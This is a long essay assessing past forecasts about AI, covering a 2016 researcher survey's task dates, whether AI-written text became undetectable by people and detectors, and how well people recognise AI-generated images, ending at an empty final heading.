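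Alexander and Levermore differed partly over evidence. It was enough for Alexander's purposes that AI had visibly started writing such essays. Levermore wanted a documented case of an essay written entirely by AI that had earned high marks, but instead he found a teacher who had given two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or less.

The rest of the disagreement may be due to timing. Levermore stopped grading in February 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and Alexander published in June. Alexander does not include essay writing among the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved, so each grader may have been right about the models available at the time.

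This disagreement has a surprisingly large effect on the panel's score. The panel gave the essay a 50% chance within seven years, so at five and a half years Levermore's rounding turns the forecast into 10%. That forecast adds (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 to the total if AI had not managed the essay, and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it had. Counted as achieved, the essay is the panel's best forecast by median date but one of its worst under Levermore's scoring. Across 32 tasks, counting it as achieved would raise the panel's Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% every time.

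### How the wording moved the dates

The dates in the table come from only half of the 2016 respondents, who named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The survey assigned the wordings at random, so the two groups' answers should have agreed, apart from some noise.

The two halves of the respondents often disagreed. For a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, the first half gave a 50% chance within ten years, and the second half gave 27.5%. For telephone banking, the figures were 90% and 40%. The essay is the most awkward case, because the first half put its 50% date at 2023, the year that so impressed Alexander, while the second half put it at 2036. Anyone who graded only the second half's answers would have judged the essay forecast badly wrong.

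Asking researchers for probabilities instead of dates usually produces later forecasts, but not always. Levermore compared ten tasks and found that asking for probabilities gave later dates for five, the same for three and earlier for two, including the Taylor Swift song. The two halves of the respondents agreed exactly on reading aloud and Python code.

The effect has persisted. Grace (2022) reports that people who named years put human-level AI 29 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 46 years away. In 2023 the figures were 17 and 34 years. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. They also regard the effect as evidence that the forecasts are inaccurate, since a small change in a question should not move a well-founded answer by 17 years.

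Analysts can get different dates from the same survey answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that they have to fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps take judgement. For the best-seller, the simple median of the 2016 answers to the question about years is 2046, but Zhang and colleagues got 2059 when they reanalysed the 2016 data with their own method.

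### Ten years, then five

The panel's forecasts looked good in 2016 but bad in 2022. Alexander suspects that many respondents may have picked a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of estimating a date. The number had to be large enough to respect the difficulty of the problem but small enough to show faith in the field. He compares this to Platt's Law, the joke that powerful AI is always about 30 years away. If people give the same number each time they are asked, their forecasts will look good when the event happens to arrive on time, and bad when they are asked again just before it does.

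He tested the idea by checking how far the forecast dates moved in the six years between the surveys. People with settled views would have kept the same dates, while people who always predicted the same number of years ahead would have given dates six years later. The date for the median task moved three years later.

The medians are also suspiciously round. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years. These tasks included imitating Taylor Swift, assembling any Lego set and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot, which have little in common except that they sound hard but possible. In 2022, 16 of the 32 medians were exactly five years. Respondents had shortened their forecasts, but apparently by replacing one round number with another. Ten years from 2016 is 2026 and five years from 2022 is 2027, so the two panels look more consistent than they perhaps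 were.

Round numbers do not fully explain the changes in the forecasts. The predicted date for an AI-written best-seller moved from 2046 to 2032, and the 2019 panel had already put it at 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language models may have caused the earlier shift, which seems plausible because researchers would probably have taken those advances into account.

After ChatGPT, the 2023 panel forecast earlier dates for 21 of the 32 tasks and later dates for 11, but the average shift was only one year earlier. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) find that 15 of 18 forecasts from 2016 had moved further away in the later surveys. These changes do not look like a field steadily learning from events. Most respondents were also not specialists in the question, and only 7.6% said they had previously thought a great deal about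 when human-level AI would arrive.

### Did practised forecasters do better?

Metaculus users have the advantage of making many forecasts and seeing how they turn out. Alexander describes an analysis in which the forecaster Vasco Grilo looked at 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. On Grilo's scale, Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points across all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI.

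Metaculus forecasts about AI were informative, but the site's advantage was about 30% smaller than usual. AI may be harder to predict than other subjects, or the site may have asked harder questions about it. Most Metaculus questions also concern the next month or year, so a good record on them does not show that the same people can date something a decade away.

Metaculus's long-range forecasts were unsteady. One popular question on the site asks when a single AI will pass a Turing test along with several other tests, such as a school-leaving exam. The forecast date fell from 2055 to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, then rose by roughly 15 years for no obvious reason, and dropped sharply again in 2022. At least one of those dates must be badly wrong. But the figures don't show whether Metaculus or the researchers forecast better, because the two groups answered different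 questions and the graders used different scores.

### The six tasks in December 2026

Five of the 2016 panel's six dates have now arrived. Two of those five tasks have a fairly clear verdict.

| Task | 2016 date | Verdict in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python code | 2026 | AI managed it in 2021, five years early |
| History essay | 2023 | AI managed it in 2023, on time |
| Reading aloud | 2026 | Unsettled for expert listeners |
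| Song by a particular artist | 2026 | Unsettled for experienced listeners |
| Telephone banking | 2022 | Late, and still not clearly achieved |
| Best-seller | 2046 | Not yet due |

The Python task raises one technical objection, which is that the question supposes the system gets only a specification and some examples of sorted lists, whereas language models have seen many sorting programs in training. Levermore took the restriction to apply to what the system receives with the task, not to its training data. Current models write working programs for problems they have never seen, so it is hard to believe that they could write a simple sorting program only by remembering one.

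For reading aloud, the threshold is a recording that an expert can't tell from a voice actor's. Untrained people often mistake synthetic voices for real ones. Most voice experiments have tested ordinary listeners on short clips, so their results can't show whether AI has reached the threshold.

The song threshold raises the same problem. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer published a test in which 9,000 people in eight countries heard three tracks and had to say which were entirely AI-made. Deezer reported that 97% of them could not tell the difference. That figure is the share of people who failed, not the share of tracks they misjudged. If a single mistake counted as failure, people who guessed on all three tracks would fail seven times out of eight.

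Figueiredo and colleagues used a better design in *Echoes of Humanity* (2025). They asked listeners to pick the AI song, which someone had made with the commercial generator Suno, out of a pair. Listeners were more reliable when the two songs were similar, presumably because fewer irrelevant differences distracted them. Tests that mix unrelated songs may therefore make AI music look harder to detect than it is.

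Neither test involved imitations of a particular artist. Someone who knows all of Taylor Swift's albums can compare a fake with many real songs, and comparison helped the judges of familiar faces described earlier. In a fair test, devoted fans would try to tell unreleased songs from imitations. The results for music in general suggest that the 2016 date was not far off, but without such a test they do not show that AI has met the standard.

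For telephone banking, the evidence comes from banks that tried using AI. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, then reversed the decision within weeks. This shows only that one system was not an adequate replacement, whereas "feasible" refers to what the best laboratories could build in late 2026. The 2016 panel's date of 2022 was too early in any case, since even Alexander, the more generous grader of the essay, did not think AI had managed the task by mid-2023.

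There is no well-documented case of an AI-written novel reaching the best-seller list. Even a clear case would be hard to interpret, because sales also depend on publicity and the author's name, and the fact that an AI wrote the book could raise or lower its sales. The survey question is only about whether the book is good enough, and a blind test with readers would be better evidence of that than the list.

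The essay is easier to assess. In March 2023, GPT-4 got the top mark on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays and which American high-school students take for college credit. That meets Levermore's requirement of high marks. The essay must also pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016 these were programs that looked for copied passages, and a newly generated essay has few of those. Schools have since bought detectors that look for signs of AI writing, and if the question covers them too, the answer depends on how well those detectors work.

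## Did AI-written text become undetectable?

By 2020, untrained readers could hardly tell AI-written news articles from human ones, which was about as early as anyone had forecast. Many people expected detectors to fail next, but as of December 2026 they have not. The best detectors catch almost everything a model writes in response to a simple request, though they do worse when the model imitates a particular author or writes jointly with a person.

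### What people forecast

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt for several paragraphs, but held back the larger versions for fear of misuse. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that the public "will need to become more skeptical of text they find" online. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, estimated that the technology would mature in "one or two years", after which people could use it for disinformation. Both statements were about ordinary readers.

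OpenAI also expected detection programs to struggle. In August 2019 it estimated that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate for real use, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. That November it released the largest GPT-2 model with a detector that was about 95% accurate. OpenAI called detecting AI text from its content "a long-term challenge" and expected it to get harder as models grew.

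The company had some evidence for this. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report that a simple detector was 88% accurate on text from the smallest GPT-2 and 74% on text from the largest. They expected people to find detection harder too. They also predicted, without giving a date, that "in the limit" AI text "would mimic the true distribution of human text", and that neither people nor software could then rely on content alone to detect it. They recommended that websites also consider how a text was produced, such as how long it took to write.

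In August 2019 a writer for the technology site TNW predicted that it "won't be long" before AI media of all kinds were "entirely indistinguishable" from human work, but didn't say who would be judging. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, was more specific, describing a trend in which human readers' accuracy at identifying AI-written text approached chance as models got larger.

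After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most forecasts were about whether programs could detect AI-written text. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) introduced a detector in January but warned that "it is impossible to reliably detect all AI-written text". According to *AI Correction* (2023), the detector caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, which is a balanced accuracy of 58.5%. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its "low rate of accuracy".

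Some people took OpenAI's withdrawal of its detection tool as a sign that nobody could do better. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI removes tool that could detect when a text is written by AI* (2023) quotes an Australian professor who thought that if OpenAI had failed, there was "probably no hope for outsiders like Turnitin", a company that sells detection software to universities.

### The mathematical case

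*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) supported the pessimists with a theorem that limits how well any detector can perform, including detectors not yet invented.

The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between AI text and human text. For any set of possible texts, such as all those that end with a question, an AI text and a human text each have some chance of falling in the set. TV is the largest difference between those two chances across all sets. It is 0 if people and the AI produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

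The theorem follows in three steps:

1. At a given cutoff, a detector flags some set of texts. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are the chances that an AI text and a human text fall in that set, so the first can exceed the second by at most TV.
2. Moving the cutoff changes both rates. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate gives a curve, and the area under the curve is the AUROC.
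3. The highest curve that the first step allows starts at a detection rate of TV, rises in a straight line to 100%, and stays there. The area above it is a right-angled triangle whose two short sides are both 1 − TV, so the area below it is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2.

Multiplying this out gives the bound in its usual form:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.1, the AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing. If TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875, but a university that tolerates false alarms on only 1% of human essays could still catch at most 51% of AI essays. Catching 90% at the same false-alarm rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

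Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but point out that it applies to a single text. Someone who suspects a social-media account is a bot can look at hundreds of its posts. Suppose an AI ends 60% of its posts with a question, people end 50% of theirs with one, and the posts are otherwise alike. TV is then 0.1, and the best detector has an AUROC of only 0.55 on one post. But over 100 posts, the AI will ask about 60 questions and a person about 50, and counting them gives an AUROC of about 0.92, which rises above 0.99 with 400 posts.

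Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this works whenever TV is above zero, given enough samples. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the samples are independent. The method is more useful for catching bots, which may write many posts, than for marking homework, where a teacher may have only one essay. But a long text also gives a detector more evidence than a short one. Solaiman and colleagues found that their detector passed 90% accuracy at about 70 words and improved further on longer passages.

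Neither theorem establishes how large TV is or whether it is shrinking. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it is shrinking, which they find intuitive but very hard to check, because there are too many possible texts to measure their probabilities. They support the assumption with two experiments. In one, small neural networks learned to imitate artificial three-symbol sequences, and larger networks came closer to the original. In the other, the researchers sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups, compared the patterns of groups in human and AI text, and found that TV between them was lower for larger versions of GPT-2.

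This is weak evidence about later models. Reducing a vocabulary to five groups throws away nearly everything a detector could use. GPT-2 was also trained only to predict text from the web, so improving it meant making it better at imitating that text. Chatbots get further training as assistants, which may leave recognisable cues in their writing, as it seems to in conversation.

### Human readers

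For untrained readers, the forecasts came true quickly. In the GPT-3 experiment, people read news articles of about 200 words and judged whether a model had written them. They were right 86% of the time about articles from a deliberately poor model, but only 52% of the time about GPT-3's. The result came out in May 2020, 15 months after Clark predicted that the technology would need one or two years.

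In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) similarly found no significant difference between people's ratings of human and AI news writing, based on 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people. This held for all six models tested, including some much smaller than the leading ones. Any ability readers had to tell the two apart was probably slight, though the result doesn't prove they had none.

Accuracy varied between readers. In the study by Loth and colleagues, people who reported more expertise in the subject were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35). Earlier experiments, from the GPT-2 period, found that training and tools could help. Solaiman and colleagues describe one in which paid online workers did no better than chance, while university students who had first gone through some examples together did much better. In another, a program that highlighted suspiciously predictable words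 raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%.

Experience with AI also seems to help. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that people who often use language models for writing are good at recognising their output. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) cites this result but adds that there is far too much text for such people to check. AI writing has therefore met the standard for untrained readers but not the one for experts. The 52% result for GPT-3 was an accurate forecast of how the public would do, but a poor guide to how well a person could learn to detect AI text.

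### Commercial detectors

Jabarian and Imas, two economists who declare no conflicts of interest, tested three commercial detectors and a free one. They used 1,992 passages written by people before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés. Four language models from 2024 and 2025 each wrote a version of every passage with similar content and length.

The best detector, Pangram, had an AUROC of at least 0.9979 for every combination of model and genre. Originality.ai's lowest was 0.984 and GPTZero's was 0.96. The free detector, trained on GPT-2's output, ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 and was often no better than guessing. OpenAI's 2019 detector was of the same type, so the company was right to expect that larger models would defeat the detectors of the day, but it did not foresee how much better new detectors would be.

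The theorem by Sadasivan and colleagues can also be used to calculate a minimum TV between AI and human text. If a detector achieves a given AUROC, TV must be at least 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC)). Pangram's lowest score implies a TV of at least 0.93, even for short restaurant reviews. OpenAI's 95% accuracy in 2019 implies a TV of at least 0.90 for GPT-2. These minimums don't show whether TV rose or fell between 2019 and 2025, but they rule out a fall to anywhere near 0.5 or 0.1 for texts like these.

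The detectors may have been picking up something other than authorship. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 30 features of writing, such as vocabulary and sentence structure. Their detectors did well on texts like the training data but much worse on other genres and models, because they had learned peculiarities of each collection. Commercial detectors are much more complex and have performed better on new material. Still, the result is a good reason to prefer tests on texts that the detector's makers did not choose.

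The research group Epoch AI ran such a test on the versions available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote passages, some from a plain request, such as to write a short story about a lost dog, and others from an instruction to imitate one of the 99 authors.

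| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) | 25 of 99 (25%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 24 of 99 (24%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) | 53 of 297 (18%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

The detectors caught almost all of the AI text that didn't imitate a particular author. They missed considerably more when the AI did imitate one, especially in science, perhaps because scientific prose follows conventions that leave less room for an author's habits to show. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author. But it flagged none of the human passages, so its balanced accuracy was 76%, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

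Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "Mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss because a model had written the whole passage. Counting that label as a catch would lower the share of imitations missed from 10% to 6% for Pangram and from 11% to 9% for GPTZero.

Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still did well on passages of under 50 words, which are harder to classify, but they considered the other two detectors unsuitable for them. The other two also did worse on text altered by software designed to disguise AI writing, while Pangram's results barely changed. Jabarian and Imas expect an arms race and recommend regular independent testing, since a detector that does well one year may not the next.

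### Language models as detectors

Since late 2026, identifying AI-written text may not require a specialised detector. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 general-purpose models one text at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. The models had no web access and no examples to compare it with. Ten of them judged more than 36,000 documents from 24 public collections, and all 72 judged a sample of 860.

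In the large test, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. Out of 9,687 English texts known to be human-written, Gemini wrongly flagged one as AI-written and Pangram flagged none. GPT-6.1 Sol was also competitive and cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

Models quickly got better at detecting AI writing. On the smaller sample, which included texts that people and models had produced together, GPT-4o from 2024 was 55% accurate in judging who wrote the prose. GPT-5.2 from 2025 reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% in November 2026. Across 61 models, detection accuracy correlated at 0.94 with a general index of AI capability. Nearly everything about models improved over those two years, so the correlation can't be used to identify which improvement was responsible. Desai and colleagues suggest that models have learned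 to recognise AI writing because there is now so much of it in the web text they are trained on.

If that is the reason, detection might fail whenever a new model with an unfamiliar style appears, but there is some evidence against this. When Desai and colleagues asked models to name the company behind an AI text, Claude Opus 5.5 was correct for 98% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and it did equally well on two models released after it. It was correct for only 20% of texts from eight other companies, but a model that can't name the company may still be able to tell that an AI wrote the text.

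Another possible explanation is that the models remembered the test material, since most of the collections were public. On 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. The researchers also tested 1,000 recent news articles, but they used Pangram to decide which ones were human-written. That test can show that the models' answers match Pangram's, but not that either set of answers is correct.

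One of the researchers, Bradley Emi, works for the company that makes Pangram, and several others helped build a competing detector included in the comparison. These ties are a reason to treat the study's scores for Pangram with caution, but they hardly explain its main finding that customers could get similar results elsewhere for less than a tenth of the price.

### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | Judge | Verdict in December 2026 |
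| --- | --- | --- |
| Clark, 2019: the technology matures in one or two years | Ordinary readers | On time, in 2020 |
| Solaiman and colleagues, 2019: people find detection harder and harder | Human readers | Right for untrained readers, doubtful for experienced ones |
| OpenAI, 2019: detection gets harder as models grow | Programs | Right for old detectors, wrong for the best new ones |
| TNW, 2019: AI media are entirely indistinguishable before long | Not stated | Wrong for text if programs count as judges |
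| OpenAI, January 2023: nobody can reliably detect all AI text | Programs | Right if "all" includes imitations and very short texts |
| Australian professor, July 2023: probably no hope for outside companies | Commercial detectors | Wrong within about two years |
| Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023: detection gets harder as models advance | The best possible detector | Not borne out for plainly requested text |

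Forecasts about whether programs could detect AI-written text went wrong mainly because forecasters expected language models to improve faster than detectors. OpenAI foresaw a "cat and mouse game", and its 2019 data suggested that detectors could improve too, since those trained on larger models' text were more accurate. But most people who extrapolated from those results assumed that language models would improve while detectors stayed roughly the same.

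In 2019, Zellers and colleagues built a fake-news generator called GROVER and argued that the best defence against a text generator was the generator itself. Solaiman and colleagues disagreed, because a different kind of model had been better at detecting generated text in their tests. Seven years later, the most capable text generators are among the best detectors, which is close to what Zellers and colleagues expected.

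The 2019 prediction about the limit is still unresolved. A model that reproduced the full range of human writing would defeat any detector that used only the text. But a company can sell a good writing assistant without building such a model, so progress in general ability may not produce one.

### Mixed texts

Most of these tests used texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. Many people now write with a model's help, and it isn't clear whether those texts should count as human or AI-written.

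Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, tracked the source of every word by recording people writing essays and scientific texts, most of them with an AI assistant that could continue or revise their text. A text counted as AI-written if a model had produced at least half of it. Of the other texts, GPTZero wrongly flagged 12% and Pangram 16%, while most of the eight free detectors flagged nearly all. For single sentences, the false-alarm rates rose to 18% for GPTZero and 34% for Pangram.

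Those figures overstate how often the commercial detectors wrongly accuse people who write without help. Dycke and colleagues counted a verdict of "mixed" as an accusation, so a detector that correctly identified AI involvement in a text that was 40% machine-written was marked as raising a false alarm. The result does show that a school that allows some AI help can't use such a verdict to tell whether a student has broken its rules. Detectors did particularly badly when the researchers tested whether they could flag forbidden uses, such as taking a main argument from the model, while ignoring permitted ones, such as correcting the language.

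Desai and colleagues found a similar problem. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose in 96% of cases where a model had supplied both the ideas and the prose, but in 81% where the ideas had come from a person. Some texts in the second group had only been lightly polished, and in one collection the lightest version changed about 2% of the words. Whether a detector should flag such a text depends on what its user wants to know.

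AI involvement can also be detected from a text's ideas. When people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to an AI 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon, another leading model, did so only 30% of the time.

### False accusations

A small false-alarm rate can still affect many people. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) reports that Turnitin's detector checked 65 million essays in about its first three months. Turnitin puts its false-alarm rate below 1% of documents, according to Pudasaini and colleagues. At a rate of 1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged 650,000 of those essays if students had written all of them without AI. The Washington Post tested the detector and reported on 1 April 2023 that it had flagged an innocent student.

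The best current detectors appear to make far fewer mistakes. Pangram raised no false alarms in 9,687 texts. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.03%, which would mean about 20,000 false flags in 65 million essays. The texts were in English, however, and the rate may not apply to all writers. In 2023 Liang and colleagues found that the detectors of the time were biased against people writing in English as a second language.

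It can be hard to settle whether AI wrote a particular text. In May 2026, critics accused a writer of using AI for a story entered in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The literary magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked the chatbot Claude whether an AI had written it, and many people ridiculed the magazine for doing so. The writer was later cleared of misconduct, and the story won the overall prize.

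Desai and colleagues, who describe the case, argue that Granta was "not naive, but just a few months early". Their results support asking a current model for a first opinion, but its answer doesn't prove that a particular writer used AI. The low error rates are averages over thousands of texts, and a prize-winning story may be unusual in ways that those texts were not. A judge deciding one case would learn more from drafts and editing history. OpenAI gave similar advice in 2019, when it recommended that websites not rely on the text alone.

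## When did AI-generated images stop being recognisable?

By about 2021, untrained people could do little better than guess at telling the best synthetic faces from photographs. There is no such date for images in general. In experiments from 2024 to 2026, people were right about 50% to 85% of the time, depending largely on which images the researchers used. The forecasts don't settle the question either, because hardly any predictions made about still images between 2014 and 2023 included both a date and a test.

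### Forecasts without a test

The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes AI systems as already able to make images "nearly indistinguishable from photographs". It illustrates this with four synthetic faces from 2014 to 2017, which go from crude to convincing. The report covers technology that seemed plausible within five years, but it doesn't specify who would be unable to tell the difference, or when the images would become completely indistinguishable. TNW's 2019 prediction about AI media of all kinds was just as vague. The computer-graphics researcher Hao Li gave a date that year, but for video.

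The question *Instant deepfakes of anyone (doing anything) by the end of 2027?*, on the prediction market Manifold, has clearer terms. The answer is yes if people can by then make basically any photo from a text description and sample pictures of the people in it. The photo has to be believable on casual inspection, but it still counts if forensic analysis could expose it. In August 2025 traders gave this a 70% chance.

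The most carefully specified bet on image generators was about how well they follow instructions, not whether their images are recognisable as AI-generated. In June 2022 Alexander, who later graded the 2016 survey of researchers, bet a reader $100 that within three years a generator would be able to combine the parts of a complicated scene correctly. According to *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), the generator had ten tries at each of five prompts, such as an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. Alexander would win if it got every detail right at least once on three of the five.

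After three months, Alexander announced that he had won, but professional image raters judged that Google's Imagen had met only one of the five prompts. In January 2024 they judged that DALL-E 3 had met two. ChatGPT's GPT-4o met all five in June 2025, and the judge awarded Alexander the bet. Forecasters on Metaculus had expected this sooner. Their combined forecast on the 2022 question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* was 90%, which gave a Brier score of 0.81 when no model won in 2023.

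In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won on the specifics but disputes his wider conclusion that AI has mastered this kind of composition. The result is also weak evidence of whether people can recognise AI images, because none of the five prompts asked for a photograph, and a picture can match its prompt perfectly and still look plainly machine-made. A month after Alexander won the bet with GPT-4o's images, researchers used the model to make portraits, and people correctly identified about 80% of them as AI-generated.

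### Faces came first

The synthetic faces in the 2018 report came from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other, one to make images and the other to distinguish them from real photographs. A GAN trained only on faces can become very good at making them, but it can't make anything else.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which people often did no better than chance at identifying synthetic faces. Participants in Nightingale and Farid's 2022 study were right 48% of the time, and training with feedback raised this to only 59%. They also rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy than real ones, which *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) treats as a challenge to the idea that artificial faces look unsettling. The 2018 report was therefore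 right if it is read as predicting that synthetic faces would fool untrained people within five years.

The next generators could make a picture of almost anything from a written description, but people found many of their pictures easier to recognise as AI-generated. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgments from a Microsoft quiz that 12,500 people completed in August 2024. The AI images came mainly from generators of the time, such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6. The researchers included both obvious and difficult fakes.

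Players were right 62% of the time. They caught 63% of the AI images, but the published totals imply that they also mistook about 40% of the genuine photographs for AI images. Their balanced accuracy was therefore about 61%, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

The quiz also included some GAN faces, and players got fewer than half of those right, even though GANs were ten years old by then. Roca and colleagues think this is because developers tune newer generators to produce attractive, studio-like pictures, a style the public has learned to recognise, whereas GAN faces resemble amateur snapshots. Judging by style can also lead people to mistake real photographs for AI-generated ones. The three images that players misjudged most often were all genuine, including one of American troops in Afghanistan that only 13% recognised as real.

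### The art test

In 2024 Alexander asked 11,000 people to sort 50 pictures into human and AI art. *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* (2024) reports a median score of 60%. He made the test hard on purpose. The human pictures included works by Gauguin and Basquiat, and the AI pictures were the best he could find, many of them from hobbyists who read his blog. He left out AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and avoided the style people associate with DALL-E.

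Many people judged by style, although Alexander had warned them not to. They took all the AI-generated Impressionist paintings for human work and the only human one, a Gauguin, for AI. On average, 40% of people mistook each AI picture for human art, which is above Turing's 30%, so AI art passed the weakest of the five standards described earlier.

Experts could still distinguish AI images from human ones to some extent. Professional artists classified 66% of the pictures correctly, and those who also disliked AI art classified 68% correctly. Five of the 11,000 participants got 49 of the 50 right, which is practically impossible by luck even in a group that large. One artist who did very well on an early version of the test explained that details in human pictures have a logic, while the ornaments in an AI picture of an ancient gate didn't look like anything, even something worn down. Other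 people may be able to learn this skill.

### From 50% to 85%

Results varied more as generators improved. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) showed 165 people photographs and AI images of men and women, and they were right 54% of the time. Pehlivanoglu, Ebner and colleagues then published an experiment in which about 2,200 people rated 200 faces and did no better than chance, according to Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* (2026). Three months after Pavão's paper, Kim and Kim (2026) reported in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* that 1,664 adults were right about portraits 85% of the time.

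| Experiment | AI images | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Faces | About 50% |
| Pavão | Men and women, the most realistic of several attempts | 54% |
| Alexander | Art, the best of many submissions | 60% (median) |
| Roca and colleagues | Mixed subjects, from easy to hard | 62% |
| Tan and colleagues | Damaged goods, receipts and similar, one attempt per prompt | 65% |
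| Kim and Kim | Portraits modelled on 70 real photographs | 85% |

Hand-picking probably explains much of the gap between Pavão's result and Kim and Kim's. Pavão ran each prompt several times in Midjourney v7 and kept the most realistic pictures, reasoning that people who post AI images online do the same. Kim and Kim asked GPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 to describe each real photograph and then make a portrait from their own description. Their participants also saw four practice images with the answers, including one from each generator, which may have helped them learn what to look for.

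The choice of generator can matter even more. Tan and colleagues gave the same 200 descriptions to six generators and used one picture per description from each, without choosing among outputs. Their 136 judges caught 93% of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51% of those from Flux-2-Max. These generators were all available around the end of 2025, yet their detection rates differ by more than the scores of the six experiments do.

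In a study by Tan and colleagues, people could still tell generated images from genuine photographs slightly better than chance, even when the images came from the best generators of the time and had not been hand-picked. The judges called only 36% of the genuine photographs fake, which puts balanced accuracy at 56% for Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 58% for Flux-2-Max, the two hardest generators to detect. Tan and colleagues nevertheless describe the results for these two generators as indistinguishable from chance.

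Accuracy also depends on what the picture shows, though this can't explain why two experiments on pictures of people had results 31 points apart. In the Microsoft quiz, people did best on portraits and worst on landscapes. Tan and colleagues' judges had particular trouble with receipts, and called 51% of the genuine ones fake. Many cited creases, warping or uneven text, which are all normal in a photograph of a crumpled receipt.

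Kamali and colleagues set viewing times at random and found that more time helped people judge images correctly. This is better evidence than studies that let people choose how long to look, since people may spend longest on the images they can't work out. Those studies had conflicting results. Pavão found that people who took longer were more often right, while in Tan and colleagues' experiment accuracy fell from 72% for the fastest fifth of answers to 61% for the slowest. Viewing time doesn't explain Kim and Kim's high score, however, because their participants typically answered in about three seconds, compared with seven for Pavão's.

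Younger participants in Kim and Kim's study were much more accurate than older ones. In a follow-up, *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculate that people in their twenties were right 88.5% of the time and people in their sixties 66%. Nearly four-fifths of the participants were in their twenties or thirties. If every age group had counted equally, the average would have been 79%. An experiment with only people in their sixties would have produced a result close to that of the Microsoft quiz.

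People who said they often saw AI images also did somewhat better, which fits the idea that the public is learning. Kim and Kim do not claim this, because they tested people only once, and older results differ from their 85% in the images used as well as the year. There is better evidence that people can be taught. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), American intelligence analysts became better at telling real images from AI ones after a 30-minute session in which an expert pointed out patterns in 57 examples.

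### One forecast, two verdicts

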